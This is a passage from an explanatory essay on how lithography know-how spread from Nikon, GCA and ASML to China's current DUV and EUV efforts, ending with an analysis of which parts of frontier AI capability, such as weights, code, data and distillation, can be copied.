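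Nikon was unusually well suited to building steppers because it had ground high-quality microscope lenses since 1925 and made precise controls for telescopes. The chipmakers had no optical engineers of their own. Nikon launched its first commercial stepper in 1980 and Canon followed in 1984, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Advancing miniaturization requires the use of steppers in lithography*. Their new lenses enlarged the exposed area from 10 to 15 mm square, according to the museum's *Development and Commercialization of Steppers (Nikon and Canon)*, so each exposure covered 2.25 times as much of the wafer.

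Pieczulewski gives these shares of the world market for all types of lithography machine:

| Company | Country | 1982 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer (later SVGL) | United States | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| Canon | Japan | 15.8% | 24.1% |
| Nikon | Japan | 13.5% | 37.9% |
| GCA | United States | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| ASML | Netherlands | not in top five | 8.8% |

GCA's share looks steady only because steppers were a small part of the market in 1982. GCA was the only company selling steppers in the 1970s, but by 1985 Nikon was selling about as many. Perkin-Elmer lost more of the total market because it had specialised in aligners. American companies' lithography sales fell from $240 million in 1982 to $215 million in 1989, while the world market nearly tripled.

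### SEMATECH tries to rebuild the suppliers

Fourteen American chip and computer companies founded a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987. The Department of Defense contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it. They first planned to do more than 80% of the research themselves, but soon moved most of the budget to projects with equipment and materials suppliers.

GAO, the congressional auditor, interviewed executives at 31 of these suppliers for *SEMATECH's Efforts to Strengthen the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (1990). The executives ranked the high cost of capital as the main reason for the industry's decline, with poor relations between suppliers and chipmakers close behind. Executives at 21 of the companies said chipmakers didn't share data on how the equipment performed, and those at 23 said chipmakers left suppliers out of their planning. Nine said Japanese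 chipmakers were usually the first to buy their most advanced machines.

Executives have reasons to blame banks and customers before their own products, so the ranking may understate the suppliers' mistakes. But the complaint about data is specific and fits GCA's history. A supplier can test a stepper in-house for weeks and still miss a fault that appears only after months in a busy fab.

SEMATECH tried to give GCA this kind of feedback through its most expensive project. It bought 14 of GCA's steppers and placed them in the factories of four member companies, which ran them and collected data. The conglomerate General Signal had bought GCA in 1988, but Tech Monitor reports that GCA was still losing money in 1992 and that General Signal wanted to sell it. According to Fab, GCA closed in 1993.

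### What the evaluations found

American chipmakers recovered in the 1990s, and many people in the industry gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tried to isolate its effect by comparing six members with 65 other American chip firms, using data from 1970 to 1993. Membership appeared to reduce a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or $300 million a year across the members in the sample. Irwin and Klenow think members spent less because they avoided duplicating each other's work. They couldn't tell whether SEMATECH raised productivity, and they point out that the recovery also coincided with a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

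*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) found substantial errors in Irwin and Klenow's reported numbers. With corrected data and more firms and years, Flamm and Wang still found some signs that members spent less on research, but the estimates were unstable. They found no clear effect on suppliers' research spending. They place more weight on the fact that members continued the consortium after government funding ended in 1996 and paid more than before, so it must have been worth the money to many of them.

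None of this shows that SEMATECH rebuilt the supplier network. Research spending is a poor measure of that, since a supplier could greatly improve its machines by learning from its customers without spending more on research. The members' accounts are better evidence about know-how. More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months, and several executives told government auditors that the results spread most easily through personal contact. The outcome for lithography was poor. GCA disappeared, and the former Perkin-Elmer business survived under another owner without regaining its lead.

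### How ASML came to make the only EUV machines

The next leader was ASML, which the Dutch company Philips and the equipment maker ASM International founded in 1984. ASML designed and assembled its machines but bought most of the parts, including lenses from the German company Zeiss. It eventually overtook Nikon, whose experience had suggested that a lithography company should make its own lenses. GCA had used Zeiss lenses too. Working closely with the lens maker and with customers therefore mattered more than owning the lens maker.

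EUV lithography needed such cooperation even more. In 1997 Intel and other American chipmakers formed a consortium that paid three American national laboratories to develop the technology. ASML joined in 1999, and in 2001 it bought the company that owned Perkin-Elmer's former lithography business. The United States had done much of the basic research but no longer had a leading company to turn it into a product.

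EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for the most advanced DUV machines. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Zeiss makes the mirrors, coating them with dozens of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. Even so, each reflects only about 70% of the light, and after ten reflections less than 3% is left. If each mirror reflected 65%, less than half as much light would reach the wafer, because the losses multiply as they do in Kremer's model.

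The machine therefore needs an extremely bright source. Cymer, a company in San Diego, developed one that drops about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits each one twice with a powerful laser made by the German company Trumpf. The hot tin gives off EUV light, but it can also spatter the nearest mirror. For years the source was too weak for a fab to expose wafers fast enough to make a profit, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer to speed up its development.

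Chipmakers helped pay for ASML's EUV machine and test it. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to buy a total of 23% of ASML and to contribute about €1.4 billion to its research. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) dates ASML's first pre-commercial EUV machines to 2006 and the first commercial chip production using them to 2019. During those 13 years ASML had machines that could print a pattern, but it still had to make them fast and reliable, while other firms developed suitable masks and resists.

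### What a copier would have to replace

Low and colleagues report that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. If a machine needed every component to work, a 90% chance of success would require each component to have a failure rate of at most about one in a million. Real machines can tolerate higher failure rates because some parts don't matter much and technicians can replace others.

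The number of suppliers also makes the task look harder than it is. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Beyond Borders* (2016) mentions an American chip company with over 16,000 suppliers, many of them small businesses, and lists market research and construction among the services suppliers provide. ASML's 5,100 suppliers presumably include some that a rival could replace quickly. Firms such as Zeiss, Cymer and Trumpf, and the specialists who supply them, are much harder to replace.

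A company copying ASML's machines can't use Intel's Copy Exactly! rule to avoid clashes between changes. If it makes its own versions of 100 important parts, there are 4,950 pairs that might interfere with each other. ASML's engineers have already found many such problems. Some of what they learned is in drawings and specifications, but some remains with people at different companies who know whom to call when a particular fault appears.

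### Is it only a matter of money and time?

A sceptic could argue that a network is just a large number of firms, which any country can build if it is willing to pay for long enough. There is a good deal of truth in this. Suppliers told GAO that capital was their biggest problem, and *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, also described many of them as too small and short of cash to compete consistently. ASML needed billions from its customers. Japan had no leading stepper company in 1976 but had the world's largest within about ten years.

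But Japan didn't achieve this by spending more. The VLSI Project cost about $72 million a year, and the government paid roughly half. Texas Instruments alone spent $96 million on research in 1977. The project also used a quarter to a third of its money to buy American equipment. In the United States, Perkin-Elmer reportedly invested $100 million to regain its lead in lithography, then sold the business in 1990. Robert Graham, the head of another American equipment maker, said the industry had enough money but lacked good management.

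Bad management may explain much of GCA's failure, in which case a better-run company could have used the same money well. However, Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* that GCA eventually produced a competitive machine with SEMATECH's help but still couldn't find enough buyers, because chipmakers were already used to its rivals' equipment. The money had not restored GCA's relationships with chipmakers, and without customers GCA also lost its best source of information for the next machine.

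Money can't shorten all of the work either. A chipmaker may have to run a new machine for months before a fault appears, and the supplier then has to redesign a part and send it back for another trial. If each round takes six months, ten rounds take five years. A larger budget would let the supplier try several designs in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds, but engineers still can't fix a fault before someone finds it.

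## China's attempt to build its own lithography machines

Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, and later controls also cover many DUV machines. The Chinese government is therefore paying domestic firms and institutes to build both kinds. To succeed, they have to replace at least the hardest parts of ASML's supplier network.

Chinese announcements are easy to misread because an advance can belong to any of four phases of development. Engineers first need a working light source. They then combine it with optics and moving stages in a prototype, and later deliver machines for chipmakers to test. In the last phase, large-scale use, a fab relies on the machines to print thousands of wafers at a good yield. The table shows China's progress as of December 2026. Immersion DUV machines, the most advanced DUV type, put a layer of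 very pure water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns.

| Stage | EUV | Immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Several work, but all are too weak for production | Chinese lasers suit only older types of machine |
| Prototype | Finished in early 2025, no working chips reported | In tests at a chipmaker since 2025 |
| Delivery | None | About five machines due in 2026 |
| Large-scale use | None | None |

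### Making 7 nm chips on imported machines

China already makes advanced chips, but on foreign machines. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, produces 7 nm chips with immersion DUV machines from ASML. These machines can't print features that small in a single exposure, so SMIC uses multipatterning, which builds up one layer's pattern in several rounds. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) cites a comparison in which SMIC's process needs about 19 multipatterning masks for the lower layers of a chip, while a similar process with EUV needs about 10. Each extra round takes machine time and is another chance to misalign the pattern.

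SMIC also hired people who had done this kind of work. Its chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung and brought other engineers with him. Low and colleagues credit Liang and these engineers with making SMIC a global company. The group also knew that the method could work, because TSMC had started making 7 nm chips with immersion DUV in 2018. SMIC therefore resembles the Chinese steel plants of the 1950s that received both modern machines and teachers, although nobody has measured how much each contributed to SMIC's progress.

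Yield is still a problem. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's 7 nm process at about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly double the figure for two of TSMC's processes. By the simple yield formula, 87% of SMIC's chips would work at a size of 1 square centimetre, compared with 93% of TSMC's. At 8 square centimetres, about the size of the largest AI processors, the yields would be 33% and 57%.

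SMIC has since used DUV to make more advanced chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) describes taking apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC made on a newer process, N+3. TechInsights considers the phone chip good enough for production but expects low yields for the much larger chips that data centres use.

### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes an EUV prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. According to two people with knowledge of the project, former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. It had generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the Shenzhen team made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it now fills most of a factory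 floor. Its main weakness is the optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML.

The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how complete the machine is. Reuters calls it a prototype lithography machine, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, in Tom's Hardware, calls it a light-source machine that has not yet exposed a wafer. A complete machine would also have to move the mask and the wafer in step to within a few nanometres.

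Reports of the project's target also vary. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) says China hopes to begin mass production by 2028. Reuters' sources said the 2028 target was for a first working chip from the prototype, which is much easier. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic even for that.

### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source and said that 90% of its parts were Chinese. According to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), the company's product page lists a source that produces more than 15 watts of EUV light from a 1,000-watt laser and can run for over 100 hours. The listed source may not be the model on show.

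ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, 40 times as much as Langdao's. If exposure time depended only on source power, a wafer that takes 20 seconds on ASML's machine would take more than 13 minutes with Langdao's source. Two academic groups are further along. One in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. Another, led by ASML's former head of light-source technology, Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with about 1.5% on Langdao's figures. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

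China could still be far from independent despite the 90% figure, because the remaining 10% could include the laser or a mirror that no Chinese firm can make. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) names power and long-term stability as the main hurdles and puts mass production of the source three to five years away.

Two Korean professors doubt that the announcement means much for chipmaking. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, quotes Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, who points out that a Korean maker of EUV sources for inspection equipment has also printed a pattern. Korea could call that a breakthrough too, but it has "little significance for commercial chip production". Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results. Soviet institutes had similar reasons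 to present a working sample as a product.

### Domestic DUV machines

After a long run of failures, China is closer to a useful DUV machine. The state-backed firm SMEE began work on DUV in 2002 and had a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011, but sold hardly any. An executive told Nikkei Asia that one chipmaker's SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in the factory (*Can China build its own ASML?*). Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei, moved faster, and in 2025 SMIC began testing the start-up's immersion machine, which is meant for 28 nm chips.

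In July 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that a little-known state company, Aishengna, had taken in teams from both firms and started production. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC and two other chipmakers receiving them first. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says that Aishengna had already delivered the first five.

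The five machines that Reuters calls mass production would be less than 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships each year. ASML plans to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027. If both companies meet their plans, Aishengna will then make about 12% as many machines as ASML. The difference in useful output is probably larger. ASML's best immersion machine exposes 330 wafers an hour and lines up layers to within 2.5 nm, while Aishengna has published no figures. The Financial Times compared the machine that SMIC was testing with an ASML model from 2008.

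Aishengna also depends on foreign suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan, and that delays at the Chinese suppliers meant to replace them have held output to about five machines. A fab also needs resist and machines to coat wafers with it. Chinese firms have under 1% of the market for immersion resist, and the best Chinese coating machines are suitable for 28 nm. SMEE showed a new generation of lithography machines in November 2026. Its claim about domestic parts, reported in DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), raises the same question as Langdao's.

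Chinese toolmakers have customers who help them, which GCA badly lacked. An engineer at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers give local suppliers the data and settings from their foreign machines so that the suppliers can tune their own machines. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have accepted significant yield losses to keep trying domestic equipment, and since the end of 2025 the government has required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. This has worked quite well for simpler machines. Chinese firms supplied more than 40% of the country's etching and film-deposition equipment in 2025, but only 18% of its lithography equipment, most of that for older chips and packaging.

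### What engineers, parts and papers supply

Chinese engineers can learn from published research which approach succeeded. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and nobody else has to repeat that work. But papers are a poor guide to what makes a machine profitable. The Harbin group uses an electrical discharge to help make its light, a simpler method than ASML's. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* accepts that such sources can be cheap enough for inspection, but argues that ASML chose the more complicated design because its higher output made it far more profitable for chipmakers. The Soviet designers of the ES-1050 may have made a similar mistake when they followed Western articles on multilayer circuit boards. The Harbin group may, however, have good reasons to prefer a source it can build.

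Former employees can explain the reasons behind a design and recognize faults. Reuters' sources said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The recruits include recently retired engineers born in China, and the government offered signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. ASML can do little to stop the recruitment, since European privacy law limits how far it can track former staff. It won an $845 million judgment against one former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

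Even a large group of recruits would bring only part of the knowledge. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that people who worked on the light source usually know nothing about how the optics work. Much of the optical knowledge is at Zeiss, which says it spent more than 10 million working hours developing the optics for the newest EUV machines. Secrecy in Shenzhen makes it harder to combine what the recruits know. They work under false names, and one of Reuters' sources said that Huawei's teams are kept apart and don't know what the others are doing. A fault that appears in the optics but starts in the light source would therefore be hard to trace.

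Second-hand parts let the team assemble and test a machine before Chinese firms can make everything in it. The project salvages components from old ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries, including restricted Nikon and Canon parts, but there are far too few old parts to supply a production line. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them. A camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive a bonus. This is a sensible way to record handwork that nobody has described. The graduates can learn how a mirror fits into its mount this way, but not how Zeiss polished and coated it.

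### A forecast based on ASML's history

In June 2026 Low and colleagues forecast that Chinese DUV machines would reach large-scale commercial use for 7 nm chips in the mid-2030s, and that Chinese EUV machines would do so for 5 nm chips or better in the late 2030s.

Two methods were used to estimate when China's own lithography machines will reach large-scale use. The first adds the time the whole development took abroad to the date when China started. The second finds an old ASML machine comparable to China's best one and adds the time ASML needed to get from that machine to large-scale use.

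| Goal | Chinese starting point | Years needed abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with DUV | SMEE founded, 2002 | 30 (1988–2018) | 2032 |
| 7 nm with DUV | SMEE's first DUV machine on sale, 2011 | 27 (1991–2018) | 2038 |
| 7 nm with DUV | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 8 to 11 (2007 to 2015 or 2018) | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with EUV | National plan, 2015 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2038 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Serious commercial effort, 2021 | 23 (1997–2020) | 2044 |
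| 5 nm with EUV | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 12 to 14 (2006 or 2008 to 2020) | 2037–2039 |

The two methods give fairly similar results for each goal, but their agreement is weaker support than it seems because both rely mainly on ASML's history. No other company has produced a commercial EUV machine. Nikon could have been a second case for immersion DUV, but Low and colleagues left it out because ASML has 98.7% of the market.

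Basing the forecast on ASML's history could make it too late or too early. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018, but ASML had been selling a suitable machine since 2015, so part of the delay was unrelated to building the machine. The forecast could be too early because it considers only the company that succeeded and ignores the possibility of failure. Canon and Nikon also tried to develop EUV machines but never brought one to market.

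Earlier cases give mixed evidence on how much time a follower saves. The Soviet bloc saved little or no time by following IBM, whereas Nikon caught up with GCA in about five years.

Low and colleagues treat their dates as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them. China could be faster because it can learn from ASML's published work, former staff and old parts. It may also want more than 100 EUV machines a year, while ASML's early customers wanted tens. Suppliers with state funding needn't wait for a business case. AI could speed up the software and reduce the number of physical experiments, though engineers would still have to run real wafers.

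China's development of EUV machines could be slower than ASML's because its suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf had when they began work on EUV. SMIC may also be a less useful partner than TSMC was, because its engineers could find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step caused a bad wafer, especially if the yield is already low. Controls on other chipmaking equipment may leave China without a 5 nm production line on which to test an EUV machine.

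### Faster forecasts and the evidence since June

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction is compatible with the later forecast, because ASML's own EUV machines took 13 years to get from that stage to commercial use. The two forecasts differ more on DUV, unless Patel meant machines that can make 28 nm chips but not 7 nm chips in quantity.

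The bank UBS is also more optimistic about DUV. It thinks China could reach high-volume production of immersion machines between about 2028 and 2031, but probably won't have EUV machines within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS points to a surge in Chinese patents on light sources and lasers, but patents are evidence of invention, and most of the remaining work is on reliability. In September, DIGITIMES (2026) reported that UBS and Zeiss put Chinese EUV 10 to 15 years away, between 2036 and 2041, which agrees well with Low and colleagues.

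The news about Aishengna doesn't change the DUV forecast much. Low and colleagues had already assumed that Yuliangsheng would be selling something like ASML's 2008 model in 2027. If Aishengna's machines match that model and arrive in 2026, ASML's later progress implies 7 nm production between about 2032 and 2036, almost the same range as before. Stronger evidence would be SMIC using many of these machines to make chips that it sells. Until then, the mid-2030s seems a reasonable central estimate, and the early 2030s are quite possible if chipmakers use the machines enough.

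The EUV date is much less certain, because it depends on which ASML machine the Shenzhen prototype resembles. Low and colleagues compare the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped from 2006 to 2008. But ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. If the 2001 machine is the better match, the same method gives 2044.

### How China differs from the Soviet Union

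China's market is probably its greatest advantage over the Soviet Union. Chinese chipmakers spent a record $49.5 billion on equipment in 2024, and they sell to phone and computer companies that care about cost and quality. Soviet factories made far fewer chips, so their engineers had much less chance to learn from production.

Chinese firms can also hire many more people with foreign experience than the Soviet chip industry could. SMIC and Huawei have recruited people who spent their careers at TSMC, Samsung or ASML. The Soviet industry had only a few people with foreign experience, among them Malin and the two Americans in Leningrad.

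The Soviet Union got much of its foreign equipment through dummy companies, so it could hardly ask the makers for help. China openly imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and ASML's former chief executive has said the company can still service most of its machines there, though not with controlled American spare parts. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban selling or servicing immersion machines in China. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, but Chinese fabs were already repairing older machines with outside engineers and grey-market parts.

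A Chinese fab that can buy machines from ASML has little reason to struggle with a domestic one. Export controls give it a reason, so they slow Chinese chipmakers down but also give Chinese toolmakers the customers they need to learn. The combined revenue of China's five largest toolmakers has grown by 473% since 2019, according to Nikkei Asia, though little of this came from lithography.

State funding differs less between the two cases, since the Soviet government also paid for its chip industry. China's main chip investment fund raised $48 billion for its current phase, with lithography as a priority. Both efforts have had problems with coordination. In March 2026 SMIC's co-founder and the heads of three other Chinese firms called the country's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation. The merger of teams at Aishengna may be one result.

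China is also trying to catch up with a technology that keeps improving, as the Soviet Union was. By September 2026 a chipmaker had used ASML's next generation of EUV machines for a high-volume product. A Chinese EUV machine that reached large-scale use in 2038 would let chipmakers do what ASML's customers were doing in 2020. It could still be very valuable to a chipmaker that can't buy anything better. Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, thinks Chinese machines are highly unlikely to compete with ASML's but calls them "good enough for China".

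## Which parts of frontier AI capability can be copied

ASML's EUV machines have more than 100,000 components, and anyone copying one has to make or buy every part. A finished AI model, by contrast, is a computer file. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Training produces a long list of numbers called weights or parameters, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model.

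People can copy an AI model's weights perfectly, which they cannot do with any factory product. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. At four bits each, the parameters would take up about 800 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary hard disk. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone may download its weights. A downloaded copy works as well as the original immediately, whereas a fab that receives a new process may need months to raise its yield.

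The ability to make such a model also depends on code, data, computers and people, which are harder to copy.

| Part | Codified? | What a receiver gets | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fully | A model to run and adapt | The ability to make its successor |
| Training code | Fully, though often private | Working software | Changes for new designs, chips or larger scales |
| Papers | Yes, but selective | The design and many exact settings | Failed attempts and most details of the data |
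| Data | Fully, though often private | Text to train on | How to choose and mix text for another model |
| Clusters of chips and their operation | Partly | Computing power, if it can get the chips | Practice in finding and fixing faults |
| Judgement of research teams | Very little | What recruits bring with them | Experience of what is worth trying |

### What the weights give

A receiver can adapt a downloaded model without repeating its original training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how researchers outside DeepSeek further trained V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's model, on 128 Huawei processors. One trial run completed all 800 steps without a fault. It used at most about 840 million tokens, whereas DeepSeek trained the original on 32 trillion, about 38,000 times as many. Receivers can therefore change a model's behaviour with very little work, but doing so gives them hardly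 any practice at making one.

A company that has only downloaded a model's weights has a problem when the model goes out of date. Like the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training, it will struggle to move on to the next technology, and it depends on someone else to publish the next model.

Open weights reveal a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a detailed account of how the company trained the small model SmolLM3, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3. A team that starts from a proven design avoids many faults that others have already found, which was also the purpose of Intel's Copy Exactly! rule.

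### Code, papers and data

Anyone can download good training software, but code that worked for one model may not work for the next. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software as GPT-4. The new model needed more chips than any one cluster had, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several. A rival with a stolen copy of the GPT-4 code would have had to solve the same problem.

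Papers can contain a lot of practical know-how. The DeepSeek-V4 report gives exact settings for the model's layers and training schedule, and describes what went wrong. For example, each layer of the larger model has 384 small networks, called experts, and a router picks six of them for each token. During training, the loss, which measures prediction errors, sometimes spiked. Going back to an earlier saved version of the model helped only until the next spike. DeepSeek's engineers noticed that spikes came with extreme values in the experts, and that the routing seemed to make these worse. They found two remedies. After a spike, the router temporarily used slightly older weights, and throughout training the software capped certain values at 10.

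The engineers say they don't fully understand why the remedies work, and *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of spikes in large training runs as an open problem. They are in a similar position to the laser builder who had four conflicting theories of his own device, except that DeepSeek wrote down what to do. People can therefore codify know-how before they understand it. A reader can cap a value at 10 without knowing why it helps, but can't be sure that the same cap will work in a different design.

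Hugging Face writes that published reports show what worked and leave out the bugs and dead ends. Tunstall goes further in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, saying that most of the decisions that really mattered are missing. These opinions are not independent, because Tunstall works at Hugging Face, but DeepSeek's report supports them on data. It lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among the training text without giving the share of each.

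The best mix of training data is hard to guess. For example, Hugging Face reports that adding many scientific papers doesn't produce a better model and can make a small one worse, probably because their style is so narrow, even though they look like ideal training material. It considers the choice of data by far the most important influence on the result.

### A training run on paper

Researchers estimate the computing work in a training run with a simple rule:

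C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations.

An Nvidia H800, a chip that many Chinese companies have used, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that real training runs achieve 15 to 35% of this, and that an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions, the example would take 4.8 to 11.2 million chip-hours and cost roughly $7 million to $34 million. With 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used for V3, it would take 98 to 229 days, depending entirely on how well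 the engineers keep the chips busy.

The rule works quite well. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a slightly different method and gets 2.9 × 10^24, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. So outsiders can predict how much computing a training run needs without knowing how to do the training.

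The rule doesn't cover how to mix the data or when to stop a run. DeepSeek's engineers kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, steady for most of DeepSeek-V4's training and then cut it to a tenth near the end. A team with different data has to choose for itself when to begin that final stage. It may also have to abandon a run that is going badly, as Hugging Face did when it restarted SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, about 9% of the planned 11 trillion.

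Hardware also fails during training runs that last months. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months. Software now handles many faults automatically, but the problem remains. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a course outline from Argonne National Laboratory, allots about 30 minutes to starting a run and about 60 to keeping it running.

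Switching to another make of chip can be harder still. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 significantly because it tried to train the model on Huawei processors, failed and went back to Nvidia's. The outside researchers who adapted V4-Flash used Huawei processors successfully, but for a far smaller job.

### The cost of finding out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, which covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. Denain and Wu estimated the equivalent omitted spending at three other companies by comparing the cost of the final training runs for released models with total research and development spending on compute (chips and computing work).

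| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At these shares, a final run costing $10 million would belong to a research programme costing $44 million to $104 million.

The difference includes basic research, models the companies never released and text they generated for training, so it doesn't measure tacit knowledge. Many of the experiments probably had results that can be stated in a sentence, such as that a certain setting doesn't help. A follower who learned these results could save a great deal of money by not repeating the experiments.

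Followers don't seem to save as much as one might expect. Z.ai and MiniMax were both behind OpenAI, yet Z.ai spent almost as small a share on final training runs as OpenAI did. MiniMax spent a larger share, which better fits the idea that followers save by copying, but its figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one family of video models. Three companies are also too few to settle the question.

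By contrast, the main run for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 took 276,480 chip-hours, or 63% of the total, while experiments, debugging and the restart took 161,280. The model was small and the team started with its predecessor's recipe, which presumably saved many experiments. Hugging Face also counted only the work on this one model, whereas the company figures cover all research.

Even so, the team ran more than 100 experiments and had to choose which ones to run. Changes to a model can interact, as changes to a chip process do, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Hugging Face finds that a change that hurts a small model will almost certainly hurt a large one, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. It calls training a "learning-by-doing discipline" and says, from experience rather than measurement, that teams that train a model every quarter improve much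 faster than teams that train one a year.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In its strict form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 3%, the student learns both figures. DeepSeek used this method to combine more than ten of its own specialised models into V4. A customer who uses a rival's model over the internet normally sees only the word "Paris", so the customer collects many questions and answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a model to reproduce the remaining answers.

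A student model can learn a way of solving problems from a teacher model's examples, without anyone stating it as rules, much as an apprentice does. Soviet chipmakers could do nothing comparable with an American chip. The student model acquires the teacher model's skill, but not the skill of the researchers who trained the teacher.

American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models on a large scale, in violation of their terms of service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its model, Claude. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI said in a disclosure quoted by Just Security that DeepSeek employees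 had written code to collect answers from American models and had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions.

Accusations of distillation grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it knew of (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, according to MeriTalk. Ruberry (2026) describes a further accusation against Moonshot in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

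China's Ministry of Commerce replied that there is no actual evidence for the US distillation claims, and that American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, 2026). Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that, after the agencies' warning, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

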